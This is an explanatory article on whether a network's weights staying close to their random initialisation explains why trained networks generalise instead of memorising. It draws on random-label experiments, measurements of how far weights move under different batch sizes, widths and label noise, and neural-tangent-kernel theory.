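# Distance from initialisation as an explanation for why neural network training avoids memorising solutions

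## The puzzle of random labels and the proposed answer

Distance from initialisation is the straight-line distance between a neural network's weights before and after training. Since 2017 researchers have used it to explain why large networks usually learn patterns that hold for new data, even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training examples instead. They propose that training ends close to where it began, and that most solutions near the starting point work well on new data.

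A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "frog", using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has as many dimensions as the network has weights. Before training, a program chooses the starting point by drawing each weight at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. This is called random initialisation. Training then moves the point to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network predicts the training labels badly and close to zero when it predicts them confidently and correctly. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of training examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, moves the weights a short step in that direction, and repeats. Many training methods also use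 weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so penalises the weight norm, the length of the weight vector.

Training error is the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the fraction it gets wrong on fresh examples from the same source. A network generalises when it performs about as well on fresh examples as on the training examples. It interpolates when it fits all or nearly all of the training examples. A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that interpolates but predicts poorly on fresh examples. Because the loss depends only on the training examples, a low loss alone cannot distinguish a memorising solution from one that generalises.

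### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, turned this into a clear puzzle. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a class picked at random, so a frog might be labelled "truck". The labels then stayed fixed throughout training. No rule connects these labels to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The table gives accuracies for runs without weight decay or random cropping of the photographs. Inception and AlexNet are image-recognition designs, here in reduced versions.

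| Network | Number of weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

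Random guessing on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of its settings. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

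The random-label result ruled out one explanation of why networks generalise, which is that SGD chooses from a small set of functions. Statistical learning theory holds that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited set of functions, training error and test error will probably be close for every function in the set. A network with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 examples does not look limited, but SGD might reach only a small part of what the network can express. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the reachable set cannot be that small. If it were, the two errors would also have to be close on random labels. Test error on random labels is about 90% whatever the network does, so training error would have to be high too, but it was zero.

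The same trouble shows up in the formal measures. Rademacher complexity is the average success of the best available function at matching random signs:

R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ], where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

The Rademacher complexity of a class of networks that can fit any random labelling is about 1, its maximum, so a bound on test error based on it gives no useful limit. Uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one training example changes, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

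Explicit regularisation does not fully explain why these networks generalise. Inception's test accuracy on true CIFAR-10 labels was 89.05% with cropping and weight decay and 85.75% without them. On ImageNet, removing all such aids reduced accuracy much more, by about 18 percentage points. Even so, the network still classified 59.80% of unseen photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

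None of this contradicts the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, a guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires a small set of functions, but a huge set may still do well on data that suit it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and denies that there was ever much of a mystery. Gaussian processes, a much older kind of model, reproduce the behaviour on partly random labels, and some long-standing bounds are consistent with it because they depend on how probable each solution was before the data arrived, rather than on everything the model could have fitted. On this view, a learner needs only a soft preference among the solutions that fit the data. This leaves open which preference network training has, and nearness to the starting weights is one candidate.

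### Three claims in one hypothesis

An early clue came from linear models, which have infinitely many perfect fits to the data when they have more weights than training examples. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that each SGD step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of training inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, only one perfect fit has that form, and it is the one with the smallest weight norm. This is implicit regularisation, a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training procedure rather than an added penalty.

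Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, looked for the corresponding preference in deep networks. They fixed one random initialisation and one source of data, rather than allowing any start and any labels, and defined effective capacity as a set of weight settings in which training to zero loss ends, with high probability over the draw of the training set. Random labels are a different source of data, so the random-label experiment does not rule out that this set is small for real photographs. Their candidate explanation for a small set was the distance ‖w − w₀‖ between the final weights w and the starting weights w₀, which Dziugaite and Roy had already used in a generalisation bound in 2017. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, raised the geometric part of the idea when they asked whether bad minima "are rare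 and lie far away" from the region where initialisation takes place.

Put together, the hypothesis contains three claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. Ordinary training ends near its start.
2. Fits near the start mostly generalise, and memorising fits lie farther out.
3. Staying near the start is the cause of good generalisation.

"Near" in claim 1 needs a yardstick, or no measurement could ever refute it. Reasonable ones are the norm of the starting weights and the distance that the same network travels when it has to memorise random labels. Results that would count against the claim are ordinary runs that end as far out as the memorising runs, or distances that keep growing as networks get wider. (The measurements by Nagarajan and Kolter came out in its favour on both points.)

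Claim 2 is about proportions, so one memorising solution close to the start does not refute it. Huang and colleagues did find such solutions near the path of SGD by searching for them deliberately. The claim would be refuted if memorising fits were common among the nearby solutions that training can reach. Random labels are only indirect evidence on this, because a network that fits them has solved a different problem, on which nobody could generalise, whereas the claim concerns good and bad fits to the *same* correctly labelled training set. That fitting random labels takes a network further from initialisation is suggestive, but it does not show where the bad fits to true labels lie. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible mechanism, which is that mislabelled examples contribute little to the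 gradient close to initialisation. This concerns the order in which a network learns things, so it does not locate the bad fits either.

The hardest claim to establish is that staying close to initialisation causes good generalisation. Labels with a simple pattern might both reduce the distance the weights move and make good prediction possible, in which case the short distance would be a by-product. Testing this requires an intervention, either keeping the distance small and checking whether generalisation ever fails, or pushing training far from its start and checking whether generalisation survives. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers sampled weight vectors at random until one had low loss, and got generalisation competitive with SGD. This result is awkward for the causal claim because the procedure has no training path. Wilson's explanation is that solutions that generalise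 well occupy far more volume than those that generalise poorly.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, give another reason for caution about the causal claim. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 while varying the initialisation scale, a factor that multiplies the random starting weights. Under SGD with a low learning rate (short steps) and no momentum or weight decay, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. A standard recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed the effect of the initialisation scale and reached 94.2% test accuracy. The network therefore generalised best when training erased the effect of its starting scale. The experiment does not refute the causal claim, because it tracked the initialisation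 scale rather than the distance travelled.

Even a proof of claim 1 would explain little without a further argument that solutions near the initialisation generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to explanations that appeal to low norm, saying they know of no theorem that connects the low norm of a single model to generalisation. Nagarajan and Kolter themselves left open whether distance is sufficient, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) still treated the question as open.

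### Why measure from the start and not from the origin

In the linear result, the weights started at the origin, where every weight is zero, so a solution's norm was the same as its distance from initialisation. The result therefore does not show which of the two points, the origin or the initialisation, is the right reference point for deep networks. Deep networks start at nonzero weights, which in high dimensions are far from the origin, so the two distances can differ.

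Take two independent random initialisations, a and b, each with norm 100. The squared distance between them is

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b.

The inner product a·b is a sum of products of unrelated numbers, which are positive about as often as negative and so nearly cancel. The squared distance is therefore about 10,000 + 10,000, and the distance is about √20,000, or 141. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, reports a simulation with 100 random points in 10,000 dimensions, where the average norm was 100.03 and the average separation 141.50. The cancellation improves with dimension. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the inner product in d dimensions is smaller than the product of the two norms by a factor of about √d. For a network the size of the small Inception, that factor is nearly 1,300, so the two vectors are almost perpendicular.

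The two starts are therefore farther from each other than either is from the origin. Balls of radius 20 around them are far from touching, which would require a radius of about 71. "Near the start" is a different region for each run, and training does not bring the runs together. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the final weights of networks trained from different initialisations and found them "essentially orthogonal".

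Weight norm is also a poor measure of how far the weights move. If training moves them 20 units at right angles to a starting vector of norm 100, the norm rises to √10,400, or about 102. Moving them twice as far raises it only to about 108. Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate the problem with an untrained network. Its weights do not depend on the training set, so its training and test errors differ only by chance variation, which shrinks as the sample grows. Yet the norm of each large hidden weight matrix grows as the square root of the width, so a capacity measure based on the norm is extremely large for a wide untrained network, even though the network's distance from initialisation is zero.

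### Distant weights, same function

Weight space has another peculiarity that limits what distance can mean. A hidden unit is one of the intermediate quantities a network computes between input and output. If two units in the same layer swap places, each taking its incoming and outgoing weights along, the network computes exactly what it did before. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives the short proof. Let one layer compute φ(W₁x), where φ acts on each unit separately, and let the next multiply the result by W₂. Reorder the units with a permutation matrix P and undo the reordering in the next layer:

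W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x) = W₂ φ(W₁x).

A layer of n units allows n! such orderings, and the counts multiply across layers. The smallest network in the table has a single layer of 512 units, so every solution has 512! equivalent versions, a number with 1,167 digits. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) also observe, in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, that each best solution has many equally good versions. These versions need not be close together. Shuffling the hidden units of a random initialisation with norm 100 typically gives weights about 141 away from the original, as far as a new random initialisation would be.

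Distance from initialisation is therefore not a property of the function that a network computes. For any fit that generalises, there are weights far from a given start that compute the same function, so being far from the start does not make a fit a memorising one. Claim 2 must instead be about how common memorising fits are at each distance from a particular start. Applying the same reordering to both the start and the end of a run leaves the distance between them unchanged, so a reordered start has equivalent fits at the same distances as the original. But two independently drawn starts are not reorderings of each other, so the hypothesis depends on the assumption that nearly every start drawn has good fits close by.

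A recent experiment bears on that assumption by comparing networks' predictions. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different initialisations on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another 20 on one shared set of random labels. The true-label networks largely agreed with one another about unseen images, though Fort and colleagues stressed how much the predictions of separately initialised networks differ. The random-label networks agreed on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on unseen ones. Widely separated starts therefore lead to similar functions with true labels, while the function depends heavily on the start with random labels. Attri and Guth did not measure distances, so their result is compatible with good fits lying close to every start but does not show that they do.

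## First measurements of how far weights move, from 2017

To check whether ordinary training ends near its start, researchers need only save the starting weights and subtract them from the final ones. The early measurements give the claim mixed support. Weights move farther from their start when the labels are random, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also move farther with smaller batches and larger training sets, both of which improved generalisation in the same experiments.

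### Ways of stating a distance

The change in the weights over training is Δ = w − w₀. The absolute distance is the length of this change, ‖Δ‖ = √(Σ Δᵢ²), where the sum runs over all the weights. Because there are so many weights, the distance can be fairly large even if no single weight changes much. If each of the 1,649,402 weights in the small Inception network changes by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 × √1,649,402, or about 12.8.

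Relative distance is the absolute distance divided by the norm of either the initial or the final weights, and the two choices can give very different results. If training makes the weights grow without limit, the distance divided by the final norm approaches 1, while the distance divided by the initial norm keeps rising. If weight decay shrinks the weights almost to zero, the distance is about 1 when divided by the initial norm and very large when divided by the final norm.

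Researchers also measure distance by layer and by hidden unit. Per-layer distance is the length of the change in one layer's weight matrix, and the squares of the per-layer distances add up to the square of the total distance. Per-unit distance is the length of the change in the weights that feed one hidden unit. If a layer of h units moves a distance D and the units share the movement equally, each unit moves D/√h. A layer can therefore move the same distance at every width while each unit moves less as the layer gets wider.

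### Why the weight norm is a poor proxy

The weight norm is easier to record than the distance, because it needs no copy of the starting weights, but it barely registers a move at right angles to the starting vector. Expanding the square of w = w₀ + Δ gives the exact relation for a move in any direction:

‖w‖² = ‖w₀‖² + 2⟨w₀, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖².

The middle term is twice the inner product of the starting weights and the change. It is positive when the weights move away from the origin, negative when they move towards it, and zero when they move at right angles to the starting vector. If the starting norm is 100 and the weights travel 30, the final norm depends almost entirely on the direction they move.

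| Direction of a move of length 30 | Final norm |
|---|---|
| Straight away from the origin | 130 |
| At right angles to the starting vector | 104.4 |
| Tilted back by a further 8.6 degrees | 100 |
| Straight towards the origin | 70 |

In the third row the norm does not change. We also cannot work out the distance from the change in norm, because a norm that rises from 100 to 104.4 is consistent with any distance between 4.4 and 204.4.

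A move Δ at right angles to the starting weights w₀ raises the norm by roughly ‖Δ‖²/(2‖w₀‖), so the rise is smaller when the starting norm is larger. A hidden matrix's starting norm grows as the square root of the width, so making the network four times as wide increases a starting norm of 100 to 200. The same move of 30 then raises the norm only to 202.2. The norm is therefore least useful for measuring movement in very wide networks, whose good generalisation most needs explaining.

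### Small batches travel farther

An early measurement came from a study of batch size, the number of training examples used for each gradient estimate. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing a tenth of the training set. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five random starts. MNIST is a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, TIMIT is a speech data set, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

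| Data | Network | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 98.03% | 97.81% |
| TIMIT | Fully connected | 64.02% | 59.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shallow convolutional | 80.04% | 77.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep convolutional | 89.24% | 87.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Shallow convolutional | 49.58% | 46.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep convolutional | 63.08% | 57.81% |

The small-batch runs ended 3 to 10 times as far from their starting weights as the large-batch runs, and they generalised better on all six networks. Keskar and colleagues argued that the noise in small-batch gradient estimates pushes the weights out of sharp minima, where a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply. The weights then keep moving until they reach a flat minimum. Large batches produce too little noise for this, so training settles close to where it began.

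They also trained with small batches for up to 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and started a large-batch run from the weights at each epoch. Starting from the first few epochs brought no improvement, but later starts gave good test accuracy. Large-batch training could therefore find good solutions if small-batch training had first moved the weights far enough.

These results rule out the simple rule that a solution nearer the initialisation is a better one. They weaken the hypothesis itself less, because it only needs distance to separate good fits from memorising ones, not to rank the good fits. The large-batch networks lost between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points of accuracy, whereas training on random labels reduces accuracy to chance. Still, if batch size alone can change the distance by a factor of 3 to 10, no single radius can separate good fits from memorising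 ones for every training method.

### Logarithmic growth

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected that the number of updates was to blame for the large-batch deficit. With 50,000 training images, a batch size of 128 gives about 391 updates per epoch, while a batch size of 4,096 gives about 12. They trained ResNet-44, a 44-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. During the initial phase, when the learning rate was high, the distance from initialisation grew as the logarithm of the number of updates t:

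‖w_t − w₀‖ ∼ log t.

The same law held for every batch size, though the slope was steepest at 128 and fell for larger batches. Distance grows very slowly under this law, since going from 1,000 updates to 10,000 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. By comparison, a random walk on a flat loss surface covers a distance proportional to √t, so a hundred times as many steps take it ten times as far.

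To explain the logarithm, Hoffer and colleagues borrowed a model from statistical physics, in which a particle wanders over a random landscape. Suppose the typical difference in height between two points grows in proportion to the distance between them. To travel a distance d, the particle must then cross barriers of height about d. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so t ∼ exp(d), and therefore d ∼ log t. They checked the assumption about heights by moving the starting weights in random directions 1,000 times, over distances up to about 10, the farthest their training runs had gone. The spread in the loss did grow linearly with distance.

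They then gave the large-batch runs as many updates as the small-batch runs by multiplying the number of epochs by the ratio of the batch sizes. They also raised the learning rate and computed the normalisation statistics over small groups of examples. ResNet-44's validation accuracy was 92.83% with small batches, 86.10% with large batches, and 93.07% with large batches after these changes. Five of the six networks compared ended above their small-batch accuracy, and the sixth fell short by 0.13 points. Large batches can therefore generalise just as well as small ones, given enough updates. Hoffer and colleagues believed that moving farther helped the weights reach wider minima. That belief is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that solutions are good because they stay close to initialisation.

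### Movement that changes little or nothing

The logarithm could also come from the loss function, without any barriers. Most classification networks train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing long after interpolation.

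A model with a single weight w shows how fast. When w is large, the loss is about e^(−w), and very short gradient steps give dw/dt = e^(−w). Multiplying both sides by e^w gives d(e^w)/dt = 1, so e^w grows in proportion to time and w grows as log t. Hoffer and colleagues point to a proof, by Soudry and others, of the same behaviour in logistic regression when a straight boundary can separate the two classes:

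w(t) = ŵ log t + a bounded remainder.

Here ŵ points in the direction of the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Some of the late movement is useful in this model because it slowly turns the boundary towards that direction. Most of it only increases the model's confidence in its existing predictions.

Batch normalisation allows a different kind of weight movement that has no effect on predictions. A batch-normalised unit computes a weighted sum for each example in the batch, subtracts the batch average, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If all the weights feeding the unit double, so do the sums, their average and their standard deviation, and the result stays the same. Doubling a weight vector of length 10 therefore moves it a distance of 10 without changing any prediction.

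Training actively produces this kind of growth. Since the loss does not change when such a weight vector u gets longer or shorter, its gradient g has no component along u, and ⟨u, g⟩ = 0. An SGD step with learning rate η therefore gives

‖u − ηg‖² = ‖u‖² + η²‖g‖².

Without weight decay, every gradient step lengthens the vector of weights entering a batch-normalised unit, and more steps or noisier gradients lengthen it further. Adam rescales the gradient, so its steps do not follow this rule exactly, but the vector's length still has no effect on the function. All six of Keskar and colleagues' networks used batch normalisation, and on CIFAR-10 their small-batch runs made about 20 times as many updates per epoch as their large-batch runs. An unknown part of the factor of 3 to 10 in distance may therefore be growth in scale that does not change the function. Dividing each unit's incoming weights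 by their length, both before and after training, would remove this effect and allow a comparison of their directions.

Networks without batch normalisation also have this problem to some extent. Hoffer and colleagues note that multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged. But the overall scale of the weights does affect the outputs of these networks, so measurements on them are easier to interpret.

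### Distance and width

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The width ranged from 8 units to 32,768, doubling each time. They used SGD with momentum, without weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation, and stopped when the cross-entropy fell to 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10, 128 units were enough to reach zero training error, but much wider networks had lower test error.

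As the hidden layer widened, its weight norm fell at first and then rose, while its distance from initialisation fell. The norm rose because a wider layer has more random starting weights. The distance each unit moved shrank faster than 1/√h, where h is the number of hidden units. At exactly that rate, a unit in the widest network would move a sixteenth as far as a unit in the network with 128 hidden units. A unit's trained weights were almost at right angles to its starting weights in small networks, but pointed in almost the same direction in large ones.

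Neyshabur and colleagues offer an intuition based on the limit of infinite width. A random hidden layer of infinite width already contains every possible feature, so training only has to adjust the output layer to select among them. A very wide finite layer comes close to this, so its weights need little adjustment. In contrast, the output layer's distance from initialisation was close to its norm, so its starting point mattered little. The hypothesis therefore applies mostly to hidden layers, at least in networks this shallow.

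Wider networks also needed fewer epochs to reach the stopping point, so some of the fall in distance may reflect shorter training. Training could equally have been shorter because the weights had less distance to cover.

### Label noise and training set size

Nagarajan and Kolter focused their experiments on distance from initialisation, varying the network width, the number of training examples m, and the share of random labels. They trained networks with four hidden layers of equal width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using SGD with batches of 64.

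Training with cross-entropy has no natural end point, so in their main MNIST runs they stopped once the network classified at least 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The margin is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. With ten classes, a margin of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability above 99.9%. This rule makes runs with different widths and training set sizes comparable, because every network ends with similar confidence.

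They also trained networks on squared error, which has a minimum that the weights can reach without growing indefinitely. The settings varied between runs.

| Data | Labels | Learning rate | Loss at which training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | True, ten classes | 0.01, with momentum | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | True, ten classes | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | Random, +1 or −1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random, +1 or −1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
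| MNIST, two classes only | Partly random | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Distance stayed flat or fell as the networks widened, apart from a slight, logarithmic rise at some very large widths. This held on both data sets and for both losses, and also with random labels. A distance that does not grow with width could help explain why huge networks generalise as well as large ones. But networks that memorise have the same property, so this property cannot be what separates them from networks that generalise.

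The distance from initialisation rose with the share of random labels, and rose more steeply when the training set was larger. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan took this as a sign that distance is an informative measure of complexity, since the weights had to move further to memorise more. However, the squared-error runs with noisy labels stopped short of complete memorisation. With targets of +1 and −1, an example on the wrong side of zero has a squared error of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.1 allows up to a tenth of the examples to be misclassified. Full memorisation would have required further fitting, so the runs probably understate the distance it requires.

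With true labels, distance also grew with the number of training examples, m, typically at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4. With ten times as much data, the weights therefore moved between 1.8 and 2.5 times as far. The growth was faster in narrow networks and when more of the labels were random.

That growth is awkward for the explanation, because more data makes networks generalise better. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured it in fully connected networks 1,024 units wide, trained on MNIST with the same stopping rule. With a batch size of 1, distance grew at least as fast as m^0.4, where m is the number of training examples, while test error fell as m^−0.43. Ten times as much data thus moved the weights at least 2.5 times as far and cut the error to about 37% of what it had been. The first layer's distance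 depended most strongly on m. Existing generalisation bounds contain the distance, so this growth can make them worse as data accumulates.

They also checked whether the cross-entropy loss caused this growth. Under squared error, with training stopped at an average loss of 0.05, distance still grew at least as fast as m^0.3 while test error fell. The growth is therefore not only a side effect of using a loss that has no minimum at finite weights.

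Noise from the order of the examples is a more likely contributor. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained twice from the same initialisation on the same data, shuffled differently, the distance between the two solutions grew with m as fast as the distance from initialisation. Shuffling cannot change what there is to learn from the data, so some of the movement must be incidental. At a fixed training set size of 16,384, smaller batches also led to larger distances, along with slightly lower test error, which agrees with Keskar and colleagues' finding under a much stricter stopping rule.

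Nagarajan and Kolter also found evidence for a benign region. They drew two separate training sets, trained a network on each from the same starting weights, and then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two solutions. All of these had the same test error as the end points. From a given start, SGD therefore seems to end in a single broad region of good solutions, though that region gets wider as the training set grows. They did not check whether the region also contains memorising solutions.

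### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The most direct test of claim 1 would be to train one network twice from the same starting weights, once normally and once so that it overfits, and compare how far the weights move in each run. The result depends on several choices unrelated to labels.

The stopping rule is the hardest of these to settle. Random labels take longer to fit, so if both runs stop at zero training error, the memorising run will have made more updates. Under Hoffer and colleagues' logarithmic law, the effect is small, since going from 10,000 updates to 20,000 adds only about 8% to the distance. If both runs make the same number of updates instead, the normal run spends more of them after interpolation, when cross-entropy is still driving the weights outwards. The normal run then ends up farther from its start than it needed to go, which biases the comparison against the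 hypothesis. Stopping at a fixed margin partly avoids both problems, though a network can also raise its margin just by scaling up its last layer. Plotting distance against both updates and margin would show whether the result depends on the rule.

The optimiser has to match as well, including its learning rate, momentum and batch size. In Nagarajan and Kolter's squared-error runs on CIFAR-10, the true-label networks used a learning rate 500 times as high as the random-label networks and stopped at a fifth of the loss. Any difference in distance between those two rows of the table could therefore come from the labels, the learning rate or the stopping point. Their runs with a gradually increasing share of random labels are better evidence, since only the labels changed.

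Weight decay can create distance by itself, because it pulls the weights towards the origin, not towards their starting point. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, each update multiplies every weight by 0.99995, so after 20,000 updates a weight that the data never affect has shrunk to 37% of its initial value. If all the weights did this, a network with a starting norm of 100 would travel 63 units without learning anything. Comparing a normal run that uses weight decay with an overfitted run that does not would therefore mix the effect of weight decay with that of overfitting. The same caution applies to the distances that Liu and colleagues later reported for deliberately overfitted networks.

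### Rank instead of distance

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on true and random labels and compared the structure of their weights, but did not measure distance from initialisation. The study used a fully connected network, the image network VGG, and an LSTM, which processes speech one step at a time. Yunis kept the learning rate constant to remove a confound in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who had reduced it towards zero during training. Because random labels took longer to fit, the two kinds of run could spend different amounts of time at each learning rate.

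The main measure was effective rank, which describes how many directions a weight matrix uses. The matrix's singular values σᵢ are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is the entropy of these shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when a few directions dominate. Yunis divided it by the matrix's ordinary rank to make layers of different sizes comparable.

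Two changes to a weight matrix can have the same length but different effective ranks. A change with one nonzero singular value of 10 and a change with a hundred singular values of 1 both have length 10, so they contribute equally to the distance from initialisation. The entropy is 0 for the first and about 4.6 for the second.

With true labels, the middle layers ended with a lower effective rank than with random labels. Their strongest directions also aligned with those of neighbouring layers and stayed aligned, whereas with random labels the alignment appeared early and then disappeared. The contrast was clearest in the fully connected network, which reached zero training error on both kinds of label. VGG and the LSTM showed similar results but weaker alignment, and the LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly.

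Yunis measured the rank of the weights themselves, not of their change from initialisation, so the result does not show which networks moved farther. Even a large movement could produce a low effective rank if it were confined to a few directions. The result does suggest that true and random labels leave different patterns in the weights, which a single measure of distance would not capture. For language models, Yunis reports results only from ordinary training, in which effective rank fell in nearly all the weight matrices of a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

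## Why theory predicts that structured labels need less movement, 2018 to 2020

Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements showed that weights move farther when more of the labels are random. In 2018 and 2019, several groups explained why this should happen. Their argument starts with linear regression, where gradient descent always ends at the fit nearest to its starting point. It then extends to networks whose weights move so little that a linear model describes them well. In both settings, the weights move only a short distance when inputs that the model represents as similar have similar labels.

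### The nearest fit in linear regression

Take a linear model that predicts x·w for an input x, and give it more weights than training examples. Put the n training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and their labels in a vector y. If the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors satisfy Xw = y exactly. Gradient descent on the squared loss ½‖Xw − y‖² repeats the step

w ← w − η Xᵀ(Xw − y),

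where η is the learning rate. Three facts settle which of the fits it reaches.

1. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the total change w − w₀ is always such a combination.
2. If η is small enough, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Training therefore converges to a fit, which is w* = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀).
3. Any other fit has the form w* + v, where Xv = 0. This makes v perpendicular to every training input, and so to w* − w₀. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the start to the other fit is ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖v‖².

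Every other fit is therefore farther from the start than w*.

A linear model with two weights and one training example illustrates this. The input is (1, 1) and the label is 4, so any two weights that add up to 4 fit perfectly. Starting from (1, 0), gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (2.5, 1.5), a distance of 2.12 from the start. The weights (4, 0) also fit, but they are a distance of 3 from the start. A run that starts at the origin ends at (2, 2), the fit with the smallest weight norm. The minimum-norm result of Zhang and colleagues is therefore a special case of the general rule that gradient descent reaches the fit closest to its starting point.

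SGD follows the same rule. Weight decay and Adam break it, because their steps are generally not combinations of the training inputs.

Gradient descent finds the nearest fit to random labels as reliably as it finds the nearest fit to true ones, so nearness alone does not make a fit good. True and random labels might differ in how far that nearest fit is from initialisation.

### Linearising a network

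A network's output f(w, x) is not linear in its weights, but for small movements it is approximately so:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ⟨∇f(w₀, x), w − w₀⟩.

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how sensitive the network's output on x is to a small change in each weight at the start of training. The approximation is still a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so it works like linear regression with the gradient in place of the raw input. Training is in the lazy regime when this approximation stays accurate throughout, which is true of real networks to varying degrees.

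The result for linear regression now carries over. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients at the n training inputs, and let r = y − f(w₀) be the initial residual, the gap between the labels and the outputs of the untrained network. The matrix K = JJᵀ contains the inner product of the gradients for each pair of training inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named it the neural tangent kernel in 2018. Gradient descent on the linearised network ends at

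w* − w₀ = JᵀK⁻¹r,

and the squared length of this change is

‖w* − w₀‖² = rᵀK⁻¹JJᵀK⁻¹r = rᵀK⁻¹r.

To see what the formula means, split the residual along the eigenvectors vᵢ of K, the directions that K only stretches, by factors λᵢ called eigenvalues:

‖w* − w₀‖² = Σ (vᵢ·r)² / λᵢ.

The weights have to move much further from initialisation to fit a part of the residual that lies along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue than to fit an equally large part along one with a large eigenvalue.

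Suppose there are two nearly identical training inputs. Their gradients each have a squared length of 2.02, and their inner product is 1.98. The eigenvalues of K are then 2.02 + 1.98 = 4, for changing both outputs equally, and 2.02 − 1.98 = 0.04, for changing them by equal amounts in opposite directions. The table shows what it takes to remove a residual of length 1 in each case. The last column assumes a learning rate of 0.2, so each step multiplies the error along vᵢ by 1 − 0.2λᵢ.

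| Residual on the two inputs | Eigenvalue | Distance to the nearest fit | Steps to remove 99% of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.71 and 0.71) | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Opposite (0.71 and −0.71) | 0.04 | 5 | 574 |

Almost any change to the weights that raises one output raises the other by nearly as much. Giving the two inputs opposite labels therefore takes a movement ten times as long as giving them the same label. If just 1% of the residual's squared length lies in the opposite-label direction, the distance rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The small eigenvalue that increases the distance also slows training, so distance and training time rise together.

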